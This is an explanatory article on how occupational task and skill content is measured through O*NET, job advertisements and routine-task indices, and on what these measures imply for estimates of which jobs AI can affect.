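# Measuring the skill content of occupations, and what it says about which jobs AI can reach

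## How occupations are described by tasks and skills

The skill content of an occupation consists of the tasks its workers do and the capabilities those tasks require. Economists and network scientists study it to explain wages, to trace how people move between jobs and, since the late 2010s, to estimate which jobs artificial intelligence can affect. Much of this research relies on the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a free public database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It describes occupations across the American economy, using ratings from workers and experts.

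### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A new technology seldom does all of anyone's job. At an airport, check-in machines print boarding passes and assign seats, which gate agents used to do by hand. Computers also let those agents find another flight within moments for a passenger who has missed one. Technology replaced the agents in some activities and sped them up in others, and nobody could have inferred either effect from the job title.

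Economists used to treat technology as something that raises the output of a whole class of workers at everything they do. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) point out in *Tasks at work* that in the standard versions of this approach, an advance that favours skilled workers widens inequality but always raises the real wages of low-skill workers too. In the United States, however, the real wages of less-educated workers have stagnated or fallen over several decades.

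*Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, by Acemoglu and Autor, models production as a set of tasks whose division among workers and machines can change. Each task goes to whichever worker or machine can do it at the lowest cost. When a machine becomes the cheapest way to do some tasks, the workers who did them move to others where they have less of an advantage, and their pay can fall even as total output rises.

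Acemoglu and colleagues tested the idea on 500 groups of US workers, defined by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born abroad. Between 1980 and 2016, when a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours worked per person fell by 8.2%. A 10% increase in new tasks was associated with relative wages 8.5% higher and hours 26% higher. Together, automation and new tasks account for 67% to 84% of the change in wage differences between groups. Proxies for the older idea, that technology simply makes skilled workers more productive, explain a few percentage points at most. These results are a good reason to study the tasks within jobs, although they don't show how far any group's pay rose or fell in absolute terms, and the data end before today's language models appeared.

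### One occupation taken apart

An occupation is a category of jobs with similar work in an official classification. The US Standard Occupational Classification, for example, groups paralegals and legal assistants into one occupation, which had 376,200 workers in 2024. Their job titles include litigation paralegal, immigration paralegal and legal clerk, so a description of even this fairly narrow occupation averages over different jobs.

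A task is a unit of work that produces something. O*NET's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* lists fourteen tasks, including preparing affidavits, filing pleadings with court clerks, summarising records, meeting clients and managing attorneys' calendars. A skill is a capability, such as reading comprehension, that a worker applies to tasks. A law firm pays for a case file that somebody has read and summarised, rather than for the reading comprehension itself. If software takes over the summarising, the paralegal can still read as well as before but has less paid work that uses the skill.

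O*NET divides workers' capabilities into abilities, skills and knowledge. An ability is an enduring attribute of a person, such as oral comprehension or near vision. A skill is a capacity that people develop through education and experience, such as writing or active listening. Knowledge is an organised body of facts and principles, such as law and government, which is the most important area of knowledge for a paralegal.

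These categories sometimes overlap. The paralegal profile lists both the ability "written comprehension" and the skill "reading comprehension", and their definitions differ by little more than the mention of work-related documents. Anyone who adds up requirements across the whole list will count reading twice. The overlap matters more in network studies, which often pool skills, abilities and knowledge areas and call them all skills.

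### What O*NET contains

O*NET released version 31.0 of the database in August 2026. Its main parts, for the purpose of measuring skill content, are these:

| Part | Size | Who supplies the ratings | Example for paralegals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18,838 statements | Job holders or occupational experts | File pleadings with court clerks |
| General work activities | 41 | Job holders or occupational experts | Getting information |
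| Skills | 35 | Occupational analysts | Writing |
| Abilities | 52 | Occupational analysts | Written comprehension |
| Knowledge areas | 33 | Job holders or occupational experts | Law and government |
| Work context | 57 elements | Job holders or occupational experts | Using e-mail every day |

The O*NET database has 1,016 occupational titles, but detailed data for fewer. According to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, 923 of them are "data-level" occupations, those included in the data collection programme. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) gives 912 as the number with data from job holders and occupational experts. Studies that report slightly different totals usually use another release or drop occupations with incomplete ratings.

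Data-level occupations have about twenty task statements on average. Job holders say whether each task is relevant to their job, how important it is and how often they do it, on a seven-step scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026) defines a core task as one that at least 67% of respondents find relevant and whose importance averages at least 3 out of 5. The rest are supplemental. None of the scales records how many hours a task takes. A paralegal may spend five minutes a day checking a calendar and two weeks, twice a year, preparing for trial, but the frequency rating would rank checking the calendar higher.

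The task list also depends on O*NET's rules for which tasks to keep. Since release 29.0, O*NET has kept a task only if at least 25% of respondents find it relevant, up from 10%. The new rule affected 466 task statements in 228 occupations that were not then due for an update. The jobs themselves had not changed, so a researcher who compares releases to see how work is evolving could easily mistake such a revision for a trend.

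Task statements are specific to an occupation, which makes them precise but hard to compare across occupations. O*NET therefore links them to 2,087 shared detailed work activities, which are grouped under 332 intermediate activities and then the 41 general ones. A task can link to several detailed activities, but each detailed activity has only one place in the hierarchy. For example, the detailed activity "Study details of musical compositions" falls under the intermediate activity "Study details of artistic productions", which falls under the general activity "Getting Information". The paralegal profile also includes "Getting Information", but musicians and paralegals share almost nothing at the detailed level, so an estimate of what AI can do for "Getting Information" may be inaccurate for one of them.

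Eight occupational analysts rate each occupation's requirements on the O*NET skill list. Ten of the 35 skills are "essential", such as reading, speaking and mathematics, and 25 are "transferable", such as negotiation, programming and repairing equipment. These labels date from a reorganisation in May 2026, and most published studies use the older names, "basic" and "cross-functional" skills. O*NET's 52 abilities are less tied to desk work than its skills are. Only 21 are mental, and the others concern the body and the senses, including stamina, finger dexterity and night vision.

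Work context covers the conditions of the job. For example, all the paralegals who answered O*NET's questionnaire use e-mail daily, and 79% call exactness extremely important. O*NET plans to expand this part of the database from 57 to 81 elements, adding remote work and electronic performance monitoring among others.

O*NET replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which the Department of Labor first published in 1939 to help employment offices match job-seekers with vacancies. The department's analysts visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 jobs, giving too much weight to blue-collar manufacturing. The visits were so slow and expensive that the 1977 edition carried over most of its ratings from earlier editions, some from the 1950s. After a partial revision in 1991, the department replaced the site visits with standard questionnaires, mostly for workers, and switched to fewer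 than 1,000 broader occupations. It began collecting the new data in 2001 and had the first complete set in 2008. Questionnaires introduce their own errors, but they made regular updates affordable.

### Importance and level

O*NET gives every skill, ability, knowledge area and general work activity two ratings for each occupation. Importance, from 1 to 5, measures how much the requirement matters to the job. Level, from 0 to 7, measures how much proficiency the job requires. O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* illustrates the difference with lawyers and paralegals. Speaking is important in both jobs, but lawyers need a higher level of it because they argue before judges and juries. Their level is 70 on a standardised scale of 0 to 100, compared with 54 for paralegals.

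On this scale, greeting tourists and explaining the sights is an example of speaking at level 28, interviewing applicants about their work history is at 57, and arguing a case before the Supreme Court is at 85. A paralegal's job therefore requires speaking at nearly the interviewer's level, and a lawyer's job requires speaking about halfway between the interviewer's level and the Supreme Court advocate's.

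The standardised score comes from a simple conversion:

S = (O − L) / (H − L) × 100

where O is the original rating and L and H are the lowest and highest ratings the scale permits. An importance of 3 becomes (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) × 100 = 50. A level of 3 becomes 3 / 7 × 100, or about 43. Working backwards, the lawyer's 70 is a raw level of 4.9 and the paralegal's 54 a raw level of about 3.8.

Researchers can reasonably compare the speaking levels of two occupations. But each requirement has its own examples on the level scale, so adding a level of 4 in speaking to a level of 4 in mathematics assumes that the two amounts are equivalent, which the scale does not ensure. If at least 75% of raters call a requirement "not important", O*NET marks its level as not relevant, and the researcher has to decide whether to enter a zero or treat the level as missing.

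Whether an AI system appears to meet an occupation's skill requirements can depend on whether skills are rated by level or by importance. For example, a system that speaks only well enough to interview job applicants would meet the level of speaking required of a paralegal but not of a lawyer. Importance ratings alone would not show this difference, because speaking is about equally important in both occupations.

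### Exposure, and what it leaves undecided

Exposure is the degree to which AI could perform or speed up a task or an occupation. In one widely used definition (Eloundou and colleagues, 2024), a task is exposed if a language model with suitable software could cut the time it takes by at least half, regardless of who does the task afterwards. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) treats this as a measure of availability because it covers the tools people could plausibly get, not the model alone.

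Automation means that software or a machine takes over a task from a worker, while augmentation means that the worker keeps the task and AI helps. A paralegal's job can contain both if software files the documents and suggests passages for a brief that the paralegal still writes.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a tool that makes workers more productive at their present tasks can lower their wages when demand for those tasks barely responds to a lower price. Suppose AI halves the time a paralegal needs to draft a contract. If clients want many more contracts at the new price, the firm may keep everyone busy. But if they want the same number as before, the firm needs only half the drafting hours, even though no machine has taken over the task. In their model, technologies that create new tasks for workers always raise those workers' wages, so Acemoglu and colleagues object to calling both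 kinds of technology "augmenting".

Adoption is separate from technical capability. Lee and colleagues distinguish what AI can technically do, what available tools offer, what workers use, and what they have delegated by building AI into a set workflow. Each is roughly a subset of the one before. They call all four kinds of exposure, so a reader has to check whether a paper with "exposure" in its title is about potential or about use. Cost alone can keep use below potential. Nissan has used industrial robots extensively in its Japanese car plants but much more sparingly in India, where labour was cheaper, although the same robots were technically available for both.

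A high exposure score alone doesn't show whether an occupation will lose jobs. That also depends on how employers reorganise the remaining tasks, how much more customers buy when the work becomes cheaper, and whether new tasks appear. The occupation could gain jobs, lose jobs, or keep the same number with different tasks.

### From ratings to claims about jobs

Researchers reduce O*NET's ratings to scores, such as how routine an occupation is, or to a network linking skills that the same occupations require. To estimate exposure, some studies have experts or language models judge what AI can do with each task, activity or ability, while others count how often people use AI for it. Researchers then combine the results into one figure per occupation, often giving more weight to the more important tasks. They must do this before they can test the figures against employment and pay.

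Some data are lost in preparing O*NET for analysis, as in the study by Lee and colleagues. They started with 18,797 task statements from an earlier release of O*NET and kept the 17,951 that had a valid importance rating. They then averaged by occupation, leaving out O*NET's finer subdivisions so that the results would match other data, which gave them scores for 748 occupations. They had data on wages, employment and education for 681.

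## How accurate the task data are

### How O*NET makes a rating

O*NET's ratings come from people who do the job, occupational experts and trained analysts. O*NET reaches most of the job holders through their employers. It samples workplaces from a commercial list of about 18 million in the United States, favouring industries likely to employ people in the occupations due for an update, and then samples workers within each workplace. It surveys occupations found in the same industries, such as carpenters and plumbers, together in groups of 30 to 50.

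The sample deliberately leaves some workers out. A few bricklayers work in hospitals, for example, but O*NET's staff lost credibility with hospitals when they asked about bricklayers. The survey therefore covers only the kinds of workplace where an occupation is most common, as long as these employ at least half of its workers. To see whether this skews the results, O*NET recalculated some of the ratings for 18 occupations with only 50% of workers covered, instead of the original 80% or more. The differences were mostly very small and went equally in both directions.

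Other gaps are accidental. Employers have to pass the survey on to their workers, so it probably misses many temporary and casual workers. It also requires good reading skills and exists only in English and Spanish. If less-educated workers answer less often than others in their occupation, the average answer will overstate what the job requires.

When an occupation is new, small or hard to find, O*NET collects data from experts. An expert must have worked in the occupation for at least a year, have five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and have dealt with the occupation in the past six months. O*NET is using more experts because response rates have fallen among both employers and workers (O*NET, 2024). This allows data collection to continue, but a trainer may describe how a job should be done rather than how it is done.

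Each worker receives a randomly chosen part of the survey and also rates the tasks listed for their occupation. O*NET aims for 20 completed copies of each questionnaire and may stop at 15. It publishes averages for the occupation but not the individual answers.

These are small samples. O*NET's *Task Statements* file shows that 26 experts rated the task of conducting surveys and collecting data for survey researchers. Suppose that 67% of all survey researchers would find some task relevant, which is the threshold for a core task. With 26 randomly chosen respondents, the standard error is

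√(0.67 × 0.33 / 26) ≈ 0.09

so the survey could easily put the figure anywhere from 49% to 85%. A study that keeps only core tasks will drop some of them by chance.

O*NET's analysts rate skills and abilities from written descriptions of the occupation, without visiting a workplace. Workers rated the skills until 2008, but many found the questions too hard, so O*NET gave the task to the analysts. Differences between skill ratings from before and after that year may reflect the change of raters rather than changes in the work.

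### Vague questions and extreme examples

Many of O*NET's questions cover several things at once. One general work activity is "Judging the Qualities of Objects, Services, or People", so an antiques dealer and a recruiter could both rate it highly for different work. Another combines estimating sizes and distances with working out costs and time. Software that is good at estimating a project's cost may not help someone judge whether a ladder will reach, but both tasks raise the same score.

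The examples on the level scale are also a problem. For speaking, guiding tourists is level 2, interviewing job applicants is level 4 and arguing before the Supreme Court is level 6, but interviewing seems much closer to guiding tourists than to arguing before the Court. Averages of levels, and differences between them, are only as meaningful as this spacing.

The examples at level 6 are often so extreme that hardly anyone can choose the top of the scale. They include negotiating a treaty as an ambassador and estimating the natural resources beneath the world's oceans. In the first complete O*NET database, only 81 of 130,249 occupational averages were 6.5 or higher, and fewer than 2% were in the top fifth of the scale (5.5 or higher).

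Importance and level are also nearly the same measure in practice. Across the 809 occupations in that database, the two ratings of a requirement had an average correlation of 0.92. They can still differ for particular pairs of jobs, as they do for the speaking skills of lawyers and paralegals, but a study that switches from one to the other will usually rank occupations similarly.

O*NET learned of these problems early. After the pretest, expert reviewers and focus groups found many questions hard to understand, and some participants got little help from the examples. O*NET has since rewritten the instructions and changed how the questionnaires present the examples.

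Even so, the ratings contain information. Requirements that involve data and management have an average correlation of 0.37 with wages, while physical requirements have almost none, which is roughly what economists would expect. Single items are less trustworthy. For example, wages correlate more strongly with using e-mail (0.46) than with programming skill (0.27). Combining several items into a score averages out some of this noise, but not if the items repeat one another. At least a dozen of O*NET's questions concern general cognitive ability, and occupations that score high on one nearly always score high on the rest.

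### Old ratings

In its early years, O*NET updated about 200 occupations a year and could survey every occupation in five years. O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* lists between 78 and 101 scheduled updates a year from 2022 to 2025. At that pace, updating all 895 occupations surveyed so far takes about ten years, and the typical description is about five years old.

The age of the task descriptions matters for research on AI. The three annual updates after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 together covered at most 269 occupations. After the third, in August 2025, more than 600 occupations still had descriptions that workers and experts had supplied before most people had used a chatbot.

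O*NET refreshes part of every profile each year, using job postings, web research, machine learning and other sources. One profile can therefore combine a software list updated this year with tasks that workers rated a decade ago. The task file gives a date and a source for every row, so researchers can check how old their data are.

The work in an occupation often changes while the job title stays the same. When computer-controlled tools arrived in machine shops, machinists stopped positioning tools by hand and began to program and monitor the machines. In *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure*, Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2017) used the text of job advertisements to track such changes from 1960 to 2000. They found that changes within occupations contributed at least as much to the decline of routine tasks as the movement of workers between occupations. Task data that kept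 each occupation's description fixed would have missed at least half of the decline.

### Missing tasks

Other tasks are missing from O*NET altogether. Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026), in *TaskNet*, looked for them by interviewing 132 workers in six occupations about their daily work. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, describes the procedure. The interviews produced 2,726 reports of tasks, and the researchers used AI to help condense these into 202 statements. Analysts at the O*NET Center accepted the statements, though some may not have entered the public database. Another 318 people in the same occupations then rated how relevant and important the tasks were.

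Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refined an existing description. The researchers then compared the two lists with reports from workers whose interviews they had not used to build TaskNet, and with employers' job postings. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026) gives the results:

| | TaskNet | O*NET |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks listed for the six occupations | 202 | 118 |
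| Share of tasks reported by other workers that the list covers | 89% | 79% |
| Share of activities in job postings that the list covers | 72.5% | 70.2% |

O*NET covered almost four-fifths of what the other workers reported, which is fairly good considering how many tasks it lacked. The missing tasks must therefore come up less often than the listed ones. TaskNet's advantage may also come partly from its length, because a list with 71% more entries has more chances to match. The advantage almost disappears in job postings, which suggests that employers seldom advertise the tasks that O*NET misses.

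TaskNet also has gaps. It matched only 75% of O*NET's 118 tasks. The other 30 or so either never came up in the interviews or weren't described clearly enough to match. Workers may no longer do some of these tasks, and others may be too rare to come up in an average of 22 interviews per occupation.

The new lists changed estimates of AI exposure in both directions. Suppose AI can help with 10 of an occupation's 20 listed tasks, which makes the occupation 50% exposed. If interviews add ten tasks and AI can help with only two of them, exposure falls to 12 out of 30, or 40%. If AI can help with eight of the ten, exposure rises to 18 out of 30, or 60%. AI can also create tasks missing from the lists. EconoTimes cites a research post in which Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI, attributes five new or altered tasks to AI adoption. They include designing prompts and reviewing legal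 material that AI has drafted.

Six occupations are too few to estimate the gap across the whole economy. But the study shows that an exposure score depends on the task list as well as on the judgement of what AI can do, and that errors in the list don't necessarily cancel out within an occupation.

A listed task can also be hard to judge. "File pleadings with court clerks" could mean uploading a document or taking it to the courthouse. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) calls O*NET's isolated task descriptions "often semantically underspecified" and proposes adding outside evidence, such as news reports and research on what AI can do, along with O*NET's own data on working conditions. Without such context, raters have to imagine the job and may imagine it differently.

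### Different jobs under one title

An average importance of 3 out of 5 could mean that every worker finds a task fairly important, or that half find it essential and the other half never do it. O*NET has treated such disagreement as measurement error and averaged the ratings. That is reasonable if the workers have the same job and read the question differently, but often their jobs differ.

Autor and Handel used the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative, a survey that asked individual workers what they did, and found that tasks varied considerably among people in the same occupation. These differences helped to explain differences in their pay. The sample was small, with about 1,300 workers in most of the calculations. Nestoriak and Oh (2026), in *Work from Home*, also found noticeably different tasks among jobs within an occupation. They took job descriptions from the Occupational Requirements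 Survey, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics conducts among employers, and used a language model to sort the tasks into O*NET's work activities.

Suppose one paralegal drafts contracts all day and another mostly meets clients and accompanies lawyers to court. A single exposure score for paralegals would be too low for the first and too high for the second. The score may still be right on average, which is enough for comparing paralegals with electricians. But it is a poor guide to the exposure of a particular paralegal, or of a firm whose paralegals all do the same kind of work.

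Even with better task data, some differences between workers would remain, because people with very similar work can make different choices about the same tool. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and found that in most occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers do.

### The same occupation in other countries

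Few countries have anything as detailed as O*NET, so researchers often match foreign occupations to American ones and borrow the American ratings. This assumes that a bookkeeper in a small Vietnamese firm does the same things as one in Chicago. If the Vietnamese bookkeeper keeps paper ledgers and the American one uses accounting software, the borrowed score will exaggerate what a language model can do for the Vietnamese bookkeeper.

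The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills can be used to check the task data. Interviewers ask working adults in dozens of countries how often they read, write, calculate and use computers at work. The questions are the same everywhere, so researchers can compare workers in the same occupation across countries. However, the questions are too broad to replace O*NET's task lists. The answers can show that clerks in one country write more often than clerks in another, but not what they write.

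Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025) used these data in a working paper for IBS, a research institute in Warsaw. They adjusted an existing index of AI exposure to reflect the tasks that workers in each country reported, and extended it to countries at every level of development. Workers in poor countries were considerably less exposed than those in rich ones, and much of the gap arose because people in the same occupations did different tasks. Computer use and education explained most of the variation between countries.

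American scores therefore tend to overstate exposure in poor countries, even after researchers account for the larger share of people who work on farms or in street trade. The size of the error is less certain because many poor countries have no comparable survey, so the researchers had to predict what workers there do from other facts about the country.

### Job advertisements and online profiles

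Job advertisements are much more current than O*NET because employers post them every day. Each one also describes a particular job in a particular place. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) presents software that has processed more than 155 million American advertisements from the National Labor Exchange, a job-listing service. The software produces monthly data by occupation, state and industry from 2015 to 2025.

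*Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* describes a program called TaskMatch that finds tasks in job advertisements. First, a small language model trained on nearly 150,000 examples separates sentences about duties from those about pay, benefits or the company. The program then converts each sentence about duties into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for O*NET's task statements, and looks for close matches. This makes the advertisements comparable with O*NET, but the program can't match a sentence to a task that O*NET has left out. To find new tasks, researchers would have to study the sentences that match nothing.

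Job advertisements also contain little information about tasks for some occupations. *Learning Occupational Task-Shares Dynamics for the Future of Work* (2020) used postings collected by the company Burning Glass for 964 occupations. For 148 of these, the postings mentioned fewer than ten different tasks, and for 39 they mentioned only one. O*NET avoids this problem because it collects data on each occupation separately, even those that employers rarely advertise.

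Even a large collection of advertisements describes vacancies rather than the work of everyone with a job. It gives extra weight to growing firms and occupations with high turnover, and it misses the self-employed and people hired through friends or promoted from within. Employers may also leave out duties that every applicant will take for granted, or list qualifications they hope for but don't need. If postings stop mentioning spreadsheets, workers may have stopped using them, or employers may assume that all applicants can use them.

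Online professional profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, cover people who already have jobs. They often include a work history, so researchers can follow someone from one occupation to the next, which neither O*NET nor advertisements allow. But people write their profiles to impress employers and clients, and they may not update them for years. Profiles usually list skills and job titles but few daily tasks. Office workers and professionals are much more likely to have a profile than cleaners or farm workers, so the data are weakest for manual occupations, which O*NET does survey.

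## Scoring occupations by routine, analytical and manual work

By the 1990s economists knew that industries with more computers also employed more college graduates, but they disagreed about why. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) tried to explain the link by examining which tasks computers can do. A computer carries out stored instructions quickly and accurately, so it can replace workers in any task that can be written down as explicit rules. They argued that computers could not yet replace people in solving new problems, persuading customers or managing staff, but made such work more productive by supplying cheap calculation and information.

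### Work that follows rules

In this theory, a task is routine if a machine can do it by following programmed rules. The definition doesn't depend on whether the task is dull. Watching the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine, but driving through city traffic is not, and in 2003 reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque wasn't either. Most adults drive and read handwriting easily but couldn't explain how in enough detail for a programmer. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this kind of knowledge in 1966 when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell."

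Autor and colleagues expected computers to replace much of the labour in routine tasks, both clerical (record-keeping, calculation, serving bank customers) and manual (sorting, repetitive assembly). They expected demand to grow for nonroutine thinking and communication, such as medical diagnosis, legal writing and selling. They thought computers would have little effect on nonroutine manual work, such as cleaning and truck driving.

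Their model has one equation for output:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

R is routine labour, N is nonroutine labour, C is computers, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because the equation adds R and C, computers are a perfect substitute for routine labour, and employers will pay no more for a unit of routine labour than for the computing power that does the same work. When computing gets cheaper, firms use more routine input in total, but all of the increase comes from computers. Each unit of nonroutine labour is then combined with more routine input, which makes it more valuable. If β is ½, halving the price of computing halves the pay for a unit of routine work and doubles the pay for a unit of nonroutine work, so some workers switch to nonroutine work.

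### Five ratings for five kinds of task

To test the theory, Autor and colleagues needed to know how routine each occupation was. The *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, O*NET's predecessor, had no such rating, so they picked five of its 44 ratings as stand-ins:

| Kind of task | Rating | Examples from the department's handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Mathematics required | Computing profit and loss, analysing aircraft designs |
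| Nonroutine interactive | Responsibility for direction, control and planning | Prosecuting a case, commanding a fishing crew |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | Checking bottles with gauges, preparing voter lists |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | Packing fruit, attaching hands to watch faces |
| Nonroutine manual | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | Driving a bus, pruning trees |

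None of these ratings measures whether a task follows rules. Surgeons need finger dexterity as much as watch assemblers do, and a historian can analyse evidence without using mathematics. The ratings work only to the extent that jobs requiring dexterity tend to be repetitive, and jobs requiring mathematics tend to be analytical, across the economy.

The ratings have no natural unit, so Autor and colleagues converted them to percentiles. They divided the 1960 workforce into 1,120 groups by industry, sex and education, and ranked the groups on each rating. The 1960 average for every kind of task is therefore 50. They placed later workers on the same scale, so an average of 62 for interactive tasks in 1998 means that the typical job ranked at the 62nd percentile of the 1960 distribution. Because the points measure rank, a nine-point fall in routine work does not mean that people spent 9% fewer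 hours on it.

### The decline of routine work

From 1970 to 1998, routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 points and routine manual work by 4.3, while analytic work rose by 6.8 and interactive work by 11.5. Both kinds of routine work had grown during the 1960s, so in 1998 routine manual work was still almost at its 1960 level, at 49.2.

Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, rebuilt the series with newer occupational codes and extended it to 2009. Their figures differ a little from the originals:

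| | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | 50.0 | 51.5 | 57.5 | 60.8 | 64.2 | 63.9 |
| Nonroutine interactive | 50.0 | 49.9 | 57.9 | 62.4 | 66.4 | 66.7 |
| Routine cognitive | 50.0 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 46.9 | 42.6 | 39.5 |
| Routine manual | 50.0 | 55.3 | 54.9 | 52.6 | 47.6 | 45.2 |
| Nonroutine manual | 50.0 | 47.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 | 42.5 | 43.1 |

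Women's work changed more than men's. Women's average for routine cognitive tasks fell from 52.9 to 36.9 over the whole period, while men's fell from 47.9 to 40.3. Women's average for interactive tasks rose from 26.3 to 61.9. After 2000, analytic and interactive work stopped growing. Autor and Price call this a puzzle, because the theory doesn't explain why demand would level off while routine work was still declining.

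The table shows only movement between occupations, because it uses the 1977 ratings throughout. To measure changes within occupations, Autor and colleagues compared the 1977 ratings with those from 1991. Occupations in which computer use grew fastest lost the most routine cognitive work and gained the most analytic and interactive work. For example, a government handbook described secretaries in 1976 as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers, and in 2000 as training new staff and doing research on the internet. The researchers found no such link between growth in computer use and changes in routine manual work.

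The evidence that computers caused these changes is fairly good. An industry whose share of routine work was 10 percentage points higher than another's in 1960 ranked 19 percentiles higher in computer use by 1997. Industries that adopted computers fastest moved furthest away from routine work in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. The relationship was not significant in the 1960s, when few had computers. The same shift occurred among high-school graduates, so it didn't come only from employers hiring more people with degrees.

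Autor and colleagues also estimated that task changes linked to computers could explain 60% to 90% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1980 and 1998. This estimate is less secure because the calculation assumes that the spread of computers was an outside cause, but a firm may reorganise its work for other reasons and buy computers as part of the change.

### Scores from O*NET

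In *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011), Acemoglu and Autor built a version of the five scores from O*NET, and many later studies have used it. They combined several items for each kind of task:

| Score | O*NET items |
|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Analysing data or information; thinking creatively; interpreting information for others |
| Nonroutine interpersonal | Establishing and maintaining relationships; guiding, directing and motivating subordinates; coaching and developing others |
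| Routine cognitive | Repeating the same tasks; being exact or accurate; structured rather than unstructured work |
| Routine manual | Pace set by the speed of equipment; controlling machines and processes; making repetitive motions |
| Nonroutine manual | Operating vehicles or mechanised equipment; using the hands to handle objects and tools; manual dexterity; spatial orientation |

The items have different averages and spreads, so Acemoglu and Autor first put them on a common scale:

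z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the occupation's rating on an item, m is the average rating across all workers and s is the standard deviation. They reversed the item on structure because jobs with more freedom get higher ratings on its original scale. Then they added up the standardised items in each score and standardised the total, which gives the same result as standardising their average.

Suppose an occupation is 1.2 standard deviations above average for repetition, 0.9 for exactness and 0.3 for structure. Its average for routine cognitive work is (1.2 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.8. The last step raises this figure somewhat, because an average of several items varies less than the items do.

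These items capture routine work better than finger dexterity does, but still imperfectly. Exactness counts as much as repetition, and most paralegals rate exactness as extremely important. But a court filing has to be exact whether or not anyone could write rules for drafting it. The newer scores also count manual dexterity as nonroutine, while the older ones used finger dexterity as a measure of routine work. A worker who handles small parts all day can therefore rank quite differently in the two systems.

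### One index for routine work

Many studies need a single number for each occupation. The economists Autor and Dorn (2013) supplied one by going back to the older ratings on a scale of 0 to 10. They averaged the two routine ratings, averaged the analytic and interactive ratings into one score for "abstract" work, and kept coordination as the manual score. The routine task intensity index is

RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

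where ln is the natural logarithm. For three invented workers it comes out as follows:

- A clerk with routine 8, manual 2 and abstract 3: 2.08 − 0.69 − 1.10 ≈ 0.29
- A manager with routine 2, manual 2 and abstract 8: 0.69 − 0.69 − 2.08 ≈ −2.08
- A cleaner with routine 2, manual 6 and abstract 1: 0.69 − 1.79 − 0 ≈ −1.10

The manager and the cleaner both score well below the clerk, although their pay and education probably differ greatly. The index therefore doesn't rank jobs by skill, and it can pick out occupations in the middle of the pay scale.

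The index also depends on how high the scores are overall. Halving all three of the clerk's scores, to 4, 1 and 1.5, raises the index from 0.29 to 0.98, even though the mix of tasks is the same, because the formula subtracts two logarithms and adds only one. An occupation that demands little of anything can therefore appear highly routine. Very low scores also have a large effect, and zero has no logarithm, so Autor and Dorn replaced the lowest manual and abstract scores with slightly higher ones.

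### Growth at the top and the bottom

The index became popular because it fitted a change that older theories could not explain. From the 1980s, and more clearly in the 1990s, American employment grew in high-paid and low-paid occupations at the expense of those in between, a pattern economists call job polarisation. Clerks and machine operators, who do much of the routine work, were in the middle. High-paid managers and professionals do mostly abstract work, and low-paid cleaners and care workers do mostly nonroutine manual work. If technology simply favoured skilled workers, the lowest-paid jobs should have declined most.

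Autor and Dorn compared local labour markets across the United States between 1980 and 2005. Places that had specialised in routine work adopted computers faster, and more of their workers without degrees moved into service jobs such as cleaning and food preparation. Earnings in these places also grew at both ends of the pay scale. This is stronger evidence than the national trend alone, because it links polarisation to places where computers had more routine work to replace.

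Zilian, Zilian and Jäger (2021, *Labour market polarisation revisited*) found that job vacancies in Austria shifted towards higher skills from 2007 to 2017, with no sign of polarisation. The vacancies came from the public employment service, which advertises only 40% to 60% of openings and underrepresents the most skilled ones. Its coverage improved during the period, which may explain some of the apparent shift. The data also begin well after the 1990s, when polarisation was strongest elsewhere.

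The division into routine, manual and abstract work also leaves out differences within abstract work. Deming (2015) pointed out that many jobs that are hard to automate require social skills, which people use without being able to state the rules. Deming measured these skills with O*NET's ratings for coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness. Since 1980, jobs that need them have grown faster at all levels of pay, and jobs that also need high cognitive skill have grown the most. In Deming's model, social skills make it easier for colleagues to divide up tasks, so each person can do more of what they are best at. A statistician and a sales manager may both do abstract work, but they would benefit from social skills to different degrees.

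### Routine work and simple work

Caines, Hoffmann and Kambourov (2017) argue in *Complex-Task Biased Technological Change and the Labor Market* that economists have attributed effects of task complexity to routineness. They call a task complex if it requires higher-order skills such as abstraction, problem-solving or decision-making. Filing and driving are both simple, although filing is routine and driving is not. Most people can do either, so a file clerk who loses a job to software can become a driver and compete with existing drivers. Office automation would then affect truck drivers even if no machine could drive a truck.

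One measure of complexity combines the level ratings of 35 O*NET items, including originality, critical thinking and analysing data, into a single score. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the items that captures the most variation among occupations. Roughly the top third of occupations are classed as complex and the rest as simple. Between 1980 and 2005, men's average hourly wages rose by about 43% in complex occupations and 12% in simple ones, after inflation. Complex occupations' share of men's working hours rose from 34.6% to 40.5%.

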